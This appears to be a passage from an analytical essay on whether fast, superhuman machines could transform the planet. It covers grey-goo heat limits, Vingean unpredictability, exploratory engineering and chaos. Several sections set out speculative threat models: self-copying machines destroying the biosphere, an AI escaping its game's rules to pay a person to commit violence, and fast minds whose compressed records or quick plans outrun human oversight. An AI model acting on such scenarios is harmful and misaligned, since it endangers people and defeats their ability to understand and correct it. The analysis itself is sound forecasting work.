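Freitas asked how quickly very small machines could turn all living matter into copies of themselves, a process he called global ecophagy and others call "grey goo". The engineer Eric Drexler had warned of it in *Engines of Creation*. Living things are a better target than rock because they contain both the carbon to build such machines and the energy to run them.

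Freitas considers a machine of about 70 million atoms that copies itself in around 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them down, its descendants could match the carbon in the entire biosphere in a little over two hours. Drifting on the wind from a single point, they would take about a month to spread around the world, or six hours if they were released from 10,000 places.

Heat limits them much more. Freitas expects that building a kilogram of such machines would release about 100 million joules. The final round of copying involves the most machines and so produces the most heat, and the faster it happens, the hotter the Earth gets:

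| Warming of the Earth | Final round at 100 million joules per kilogram | At 100,000 joules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 19 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 39 °C | 46 days | about an hour |
| 92 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

These times leave out the greenhouse effect, and using a more realistic figure for how well the Earth radiates heat would lengthen them by about 40 per cent. After 92 °C of warming, Freitas's model Earth reaches the boiling point of water, and the machines can no longer use the wet chemistry they need to feed. The right-hand column assumes almost perfectly efficient machines, and Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

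Freitas concluded that machines that copied themselves quickly would be detectable by their heat, and that slow ones would leave people time to respond. Peter McCluskey replied that the machines would not have to convert everything. They could turn a tenth of the living matter they reached into copies and store the rest, which would kill the biosphere about ten times faster for the same heat. Freitas had estimated that complete conversion with 4 °C of warming would take 20 months. By McCluskey's reasoning, the biosphere could be killed in about two. Freitas's optimism also depends on effective defences, since detecting the machines would not stop them.

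The same paper shows that a small volume of machinery could heat a planet. Freitas expects working nanomachines to use between 100,000 and a billion watts per cubic metre. At ten million watts per cubic metre, two cubic kilometres of them would release 20,000 TW of heat.

Experts disagree about whether anyone could build such machines. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that a mechanical arm could not put atoms together as Drexler imagined, because the arm's own atoms would take up space and stick to things. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, lists the physicist Richard Jones and the Royal Society among Drexler's other critics. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that his critics had misunderstood him and that "atom by atom" was an inaccurate popular description of his proposal. Edge's *MOLECULAR MANUFACTURING* reported that most mainstream scientists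 paid little attention to the more radical claims. When The Spectator asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks about Yudkowsky and Soares's ending, he said it was "crap".

Bacteria show that molecular machines can copy themselves, some in 15 to 20 minutes. But bacteria can digest only certain foods, and they need suitable temperatures and acidity. Nobody has shown that a machine could copy itself as fast as a bacterium and also eat everything. Freitas thought building one would take a long and deliberate effort. A generator that ran on fusion and copied itself every hour would be even harder to build, and answering Smalley's objection would not show that one is possible.

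### Lovelock's cool planet

Lovelock expected machines to keep the Earth cool. He considered overheating the greatest threat to life, since the Sun is slowly getting brighter, and in *Novacene* he argued that his cyborgs would face the same danger. He thought they would notice that living things already help keep the temperature down, and would preserve the biosphere, including humans, out of self-interest. He therefore considered a war between humans and machines very unlikely. He suggested mirrors as an additional way to cool the planet.

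The usual reply is that machines may tolerate conditions that kill us. Freitas notes that diamond does not burn in air until about 600 to 800 °C, and that sapphire softens only at around 1,800 °C. Today's chips tolerate much less heat. The minimum energy for erasing a bit also rises in proportion to absolute temperature, so it would be 29 per cent higher at 100 °C than at 16 °C. That is a reason to prefer a cool planet, but perhaps not a strong one if cooling meant giving up most of the available power. Machines that needed to be cool could also refrigerate themselves and let the rest of the planet warm.

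Mirrors in space would let them use the power and still keep the planet cool. To offset the heat from a thousandfold rise in power use, the mirrors would have to block about 16 per cent of the sunlight. That would take some 21 million square kilometres of mirror, an area somewhat larger than Russia. Goldblatt and Watson worry that sunshades in space might need too much maintenance, but an industry of that size could probably maintain them.

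If the mirrors blocked all sunlight, machines could release 122,000 TW of heat without changing the Earth's present average temperature. This would keep the planet as cool as Lovelock hoped, but plants could not grow without sunlight.

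## What humans could and could not foresee

### Method, outcome, timing and side effects

Someone in the eleventh century could have guessed that people would one day cool their houses, because people already wanted cool houses and would probably keep looking for ways to get them, but could not have guessed how. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that even a sketch of an air conditioner would not have looked like a solution to them, because they did not know the facts that explain why it works. They also could not have guessed the timing, about nine centuries later, or the side effects. For decades many air conditioners ran on gases that damage the ozone layer, which the chemists who introduced those gases did not expect either.

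People who say that humans could not foresee what a fast machine would do may mean any of these four things, and evidence about one often has little bearing on the others. For example, a side effect can be easier to predict than the machine's method. If machines on Earth used a thousand times as much power as we do now, nearly all of it would end up as heat, whatever they used it for.

### Vinge's argument and the chess reply

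Vinge came to the idea through a problem in writing fiction. After his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!", he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. In a passage reprinted in *Vingean uncertainty*, he recalls that the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge decided that extrapolation fails once the characters are cleverer than the writer.

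Chess gives a more exact version of the argument. If you could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must sometimes fail to predict its moves. The argument doesn't apply to very simple games such as noughts and crosses, in which people already know the best move. It also assumes that you predict without a machine's help, since you could run a second copy of Deep Blue to see its move.

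Yudkowsky accepts this argument but holds that we can still know some things. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it would succeed. An observer who guessed each of its moves correctly half the time would predict all 40 of its moves in a long game about once in a trillion games (0.5⁴⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹²), but could name the winner nearly every time. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as a chess program gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move and more sure of the result.

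*Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the difference with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. You write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's possible moves is, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your predictions for any single turn are then the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect that the move is better than you realized, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, you assume it is a mistake.

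To predict Deep Blue's win, an observer needs to know its goal, which the rules of chess supply. Nothing similar supplies the goal of a machine acting in the wider world. If we know only that it will probably achieve its goal, we can't tell what will happen to the Earth. *Vingean uncertainty* suggests that we could still infer something. If we found superconducting cables in an alien machine, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, we might predict that a machine with ambitious goals will seek energy, even if we don't know what those goals are.

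The rules of chess also limit what the program can do. Yudkowsky notes that a beginner can't imagine all its possible strategies on the board but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. He describes a perfect noughts-and-crosses player that gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. A program with access to the outside world has far more options than the rules of its game allow. Its unexpected moves are not always good ones, however. Yudkowsky points out that a machine can surprise us without being cleverer than we are, for example by searching among options that people find hard to think about.

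In an email debate about Vinge's ideas, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed how much a lesser mind can know about a greater one. Hal Finney, a programmer, took up the common comparison between humans and insects. Butterflies avoid people because they avoid all large animals, and lice and cockroaches live off us very successfully. The insects' instincts amount to a crude but useful model of human behaviour, and Finney concluded that humans might likewise predict some simple things about much greater minds.

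The comparison with insects is less reassuring than it sounds. Insects' instincts fit people because their ancestors lived among large animals for millions of years, but those instincts don't cover anything new, such as pesticides or a motorway through a meadow. Humans would have no such history with a very fast machine. We might still predict some of its behaviour from physics or economics, but we could easily miss a side effect that killed us.

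Vinge claimed less in that debate than his image of a wall suggests. He said superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and that this claim did not specify what the world would be like afterwards. Hanson replied that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge also guessed at what would follow the arrival of greater-than-human minds. He predicted that these minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and that parts of a self could be copied and merged. He thought their arrival would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers responsible.

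### What speed adds

A machine can be unpredictable just because it is fast. Deep Blue, for example, examined about 200 million chess positions a second, using rules its programmers had written or approved. A person checking one position a second without sleeping would need more than six years to repeat one second of its work. They could understand every step but not finish in time to predict the move.

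If a machine thought like a human but 10,000 times faster, an equally clever person could in principle work through the same thoughts, but a week of the machine's thinking would take that person about 190 years. At 100 times human speed, it would take nearly two years, and at ten times, 70 days. Hutter suggests that outsiders could for a while record what fast minds did and study it in slow motion, but they would keep falling further behind.

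Understanding an idea is usually quicker than finding it, so these figures exaggerate the delay. Suppose a mathematician can read in a week a proof that took someone else two years to find. Reading is then about 100 times faster than finding. If a machine thinks 10,000 times faster than people, one person would need 100 weeks to read just the successful results from each week of its work. A hundred readers could keep up if the results fell into separate topics. But OpenAI's recent proofs show that reading can also be slow, especially when the proof is badly written.

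Hutter gives another reason why humans might not understand a recording of fast minds. Such minds would want to save memory by compressing their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decode it. If the minds were also much cleverer than us, slowing them down would not make them intelligible. Hutter thinks slowing them down would work only if humans were already close to the highest possible intelligence, which he considers unlikely.

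The main difficulty with a mind that is merely fast is that people may understand its plan too late, especially if the plan can also be carried out quickly. If the plan takes three days to carry out through computers and a month to understand, people will find out what happened only afterwards. If it requires two years of building, they may have time to work out what the buildings are for.

Accumulated knowledge could make even a human-level mind seem alien to us. The air conditioner was invented about nine centuries after the eleventh century, and a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would experience that much time in 33 days. In the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky asked whether readers would accept that the world in a million years might look unknowable to us, even if progress stayed slow. He argued that anyone who says yes is disputing only when such a world will arrive. At a millionfold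 speed-up, the machine would do a million years of thinking in one year.

A fast mind could surprise us with its ideas if it knew enough that we didn't, even if it weren't a better kind of mind than ours. But nine centuries of thought alone would not have produced the air conditioner. Its inventors also relied on experiments with gases, metals and electricity, which a fast thinker can't replace just by thinking longer. This argument is therefore strongest for mathematics and software.

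Accumulated knowledge can also be taught. A child from the eleventh century who grew up today could learn how an air conditioner works, whereas a dog could never be taught this. If a machine thinks only thoughts that a human could have, people could eventually learn what it knows, though this might take generations. Vinge made a similar distinction in 1998. He thought that human minds copied and run faster "would not become much greater within themselves", but that outsiders would still see a form of superhumanity.

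### Limits on any inventor

Humans can sometimes predict what a more intelligent inventor will fail to do. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued that AI able to do nearly all valuable work as cheaply as humans had a 0.4 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. Their descriptions of what AI could not do are now out of date, but part of their argument rests on physics, which has not changed.

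One of their examples is the field-effect transistor, the kind of switch in nearly all chips. A voltage controls how much current flows through it. Because heat jostles the electrons, changing the current tenfold takes a voltage change of at least

(kT ÷ e) × ln 10 ≈ 0.026 × 2.3 ≈ 0.06 volts

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, T is the absolute temperature (here 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature) and e is the charge of an electron. To cut the current to a millionth when the switch is off, the voltage must change by six times as much, or 0.36 volts. Energy use rises with the square of the voltage, so this limits how efficient the switch can be. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude that no new material or clever shape would get round it.

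The limit applies only to conventional field-effect transistors. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders name two other devices that can beat it, the tunnel transistor and the negative-capacitance transistor. They gave a 20 per cent chance that someone would have a better device ready for mass production by about 2035, and only a 5 per cent chance that such a device would be more than ten times better. A cleverer inventor might well do more with these alternatives than they expected, but still couldn't make a conventional transistor beat the limit, because it is set by thermodynamics.

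We can predict some limits without knowing how such machines would work, because they apply to every design. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that 100 million human-level AIs using a gigawatt each would need 10¹⁷ watts, nearly as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Running that many at that power would overheat the planet.

### Exploratory engineering

Exploratory engineering uses known physics to work out what a future technology could do before anyone can build it. One example is Binder's design for a solar power system that doubles every 16 days. In another, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg started from a 1980s design for a self-copying space probe and argued that humanity could begin colonising every galaxy within reach after only decades of preparation.

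Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes combining this method with explicit assumptions about AI. The researcher precisely defines a particular technology and states how many AI workers there are, how capable and fast they are, and what equipment they can use. They then estimate how long the workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources the work would need. By changing one assumption at a time, for example from human speed to 100 times human speed, they can find out which assumptions matter. The only public example Epoch AI knows of that comes close is Binder's.

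The strongest historical example is probably the space rocket. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation that relates a rocket's gain in speed to its fuel:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the Earth. By the rocket equation, one that burns hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust can leave at around 4.5 kilometres per second, needs a starting mass of 12 kilograms for each kilogram that escapes. One that burns gunpowder, whose exhaust leaves at around one kilometre per second, needs about 73 tonnes. Air resistance and the time spent climbing against gravity raise both figures. People could therefore use the equation to foresee that liquid fuels might work and gunpowder would not, but they couldn't use it to foresee who would build the rocket or when.

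Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years ahead with his proposal for communication satellites. The time T that a satellite takes to circle the Earth depends on its distance r from the Earth's centre:

r³ = GMT² ÷ 4π²

where G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the Earth. If T is one day, r is about 42,200 kilometres, which puts the satellite 35,800 kilometres above the ground. A satellite at that height above the equator stays over the same spot, and three of them can relay signals to nearly the whole world.

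Exploratory engineering can be useful even if nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI imagines a billion AIs, each at least as good as the best human experts. If they could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much cleverer ones surely could too. This argument sets a minimum for what the cleverer machines could do, provided they have at least the same equipment, and physics sets a maximum. There may be a very wide range between the two about which humans can say little.

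### How past forecasts turned out

Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose its examples to support its case and that the method might look much worse if all its failures were known. It also says that the general record of futurists "really doesn't look so bad".

Clarke's own record is mixed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders checked a table of future inventions that he published later, with a warning not to take it too seriously. By 2020, ten of the inventions still did not exist, including fusion power, weather control and colonies on other planets, and people were not close to two more. Four predictions were roughly right, including personal radios and translating machines, though two of the four were far behind schedule. Clarke had based his satellite proposal on the physics of orbits, but for the table he extrapolated from past progress. That probably explains much of the difference in accuracy, because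 the physics of orbits does not depend on what engineers do next.

Forecasts of self-driving cars show how badly people can judge timing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 31 predictions made between 1940 and 2023, and grade 27 as too optimistic and the other four as unknown. Eight of the 31 came from one person, Tesla's chief executive. The grading also assumes that forecasters meant cars in widespread use or on sale, and a few predictions would get better grades if trials and pilot taxi services counted. The forecasters were wrong about the date but right that cars could drive themselves. By 2023, one of the two writers was regularly riding in a driverless taxi.

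People have also wrongly declared technologies impossible. In 1920, the *New York Times* dismissed spaceflight as impossible, arguing that a rocket would have nothing to push against in a vacuum. It printed a retraction in 1969, while astronauts were on their way to the Moon. Such claims are risky because, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain, proving that a technology is impossible requires ruling out every possible design, including those nobody has thought of.

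People can often see new technologies coming long before they arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list six major improvements to transistors and how they are made, which were the first six that came to mind. Each took between 12 and 40 years to get from a prototype to mass production. Someone who read the right research papers in 1988 could have learned about a type of transistor that Samsung began mass-producing in 2022, though they would also have read about many ideas that came to nothing.

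These cases were hand-picked, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all forecasts succeed. They suggest that people are better at working out what is possible than at predicting when it will happen. A fast-thinking machine would make timing even harder to predict, because all these delays come from research at human speed. If development went ten times faster, Tsiolkovsky's 41 years of warning would shrink to about four.

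### What the machine could not foresee

The machine would also have trouble predicting the consequences of its actions. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start quickly grow until they change the result completely. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how severely this limits prediction in a simplified version of the game.

A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of two centimetres and a gap L of five centimetres to the next. Let b be the distance by which the ball's path would miss the centre of a disk if it went straight on. If the ball hits the disk at angle θ, then

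b = R sin θ

An error of db in the ball's position therefore changes the angle by dθ = db ÷ (R cos θ). The bounce doubles this, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by 2dθ. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, its position is off by at least

2L dθ = 2L db ÷ (R cos θ) ≥ (2L ÷ R) db = 5 db

since cos θ can't exceed 1. The error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts as small as an atom, it grows like this:

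| Bounces | Error in position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 millionths of a millimetre |
| 4 | 0.00006 millimetres |
| 8 | 0.04 millimetres |
| 12 | 2.4 centimetres |

If a player knows the ball's starting position to a hundredth of a millimetre, the error in its predicted position exceeds the radius of a disk after five bounces, so the player can't say whether the ball will hit the next disk. Measuring the starting position 100,000 times more precisely would extend the prediction by only seven bounces, to 12. Quantum mechanics prevents much further improvement, because fixing the position more exactly makes the speed less certain. Thinking faster would not extend the prediction, because the calculation is already easy and only a more precise measurement is missing.

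Good pinball players still win because, as Heninger explains, they catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, avoiding the parts of the table where it moves chaotically. In his simplified game, the player can't touch the ball after launching it. A player who could nudge it after each bounce would only have to predict one bounce at a time. If the ball moved at one metre per second, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would have more than eight subjective minutes between bounces to plan the nudge. Thinking faster is therefore much more useful for controlling a chaotic system than for predicting it.

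Ecosystems would be harder to control. Even a very simple model of an animal population can be chaotic. Let x be this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and suppose that next year's is

4x(1 − x)

In a simple population model, a small error in the number of animals doubles every year on average, so even a count accurate to one part in a million gives a useless forecast after about 20 years. A real forest contains thousands of species that affect one another, and nobody has counted most of them. A machine that changed the forest's temperature or water supply would also create conditions for which it had no data. It could try the change on a small plot first, but trees take decades to respond.

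Neither people nor the machine could predict exactly which species would survive a change to the planet, but both could predict the broad result of a large enough change. For example, a forest without sunlight dies. The machine might prefer to avoid what it can't predict, as pinball players do. In that case, it could have a reason to replace the forest with something simpler, such as a field of solar panels.

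### Does surprise make a vast change more likely?

If we could foresee nothing about the outcome, we could not foresee that it would be vast. The machine might transform the planet, or it might do something so small or strange that we hardly noticed. Someone who predicts an unforeseeable transformation of the Earth must therefore mean that they can foresee the outcome in broad terms, but not the method, the date or the side effects. This is consistent, just as someone could predict that Deep Blue would win without predicting its moves. But the prediction needs evidence about the outcome. Unpredictable moves are not such evidence, because the moves of RandomBlue, a program that plays at random and loses, are just as hard to predict as Deep Blue's.

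In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, machines keep turning a fixed amount of matter into better computers. The society inside them becomes too fast for outsiders to follow, but it doesn't need any more of the planet. In an outward explosion, machines turn more and more matter into computers and soon compete with people for it. Both are equally mysterious from outside, so expecting not to understand the future doesn't help us predict whether machines will use more of the planet.

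We don't know all the obstacles to planetary change, or all the routes to it. Suppose a forecaster who considers only known routes gives it a 30 per cent chance. Unknown obstacles might halve this to 15 per cent. Unknown routes might then succeed in a fifth of the remaining 85 per cent of cases, adding 17 points for a total of 32 per cent. These numbers are invented, and others would move the total up or down. Without some reason to expect more unknown routes than unknown obstacles, we can't say whether to raise or lower the forecast.

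Unforeseeability is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that nothing will happen. A critic who shows that molecular nanotechnology won't work, for instance, has ruled out one method, and a machine with much more thinking time might find another. That may be a good reason to be careful about building the machine. This uncertainty makes a vast change harder to rule out, but anyone who thinks such a change is likely still needs evidence about what the machine could build and how quickly.
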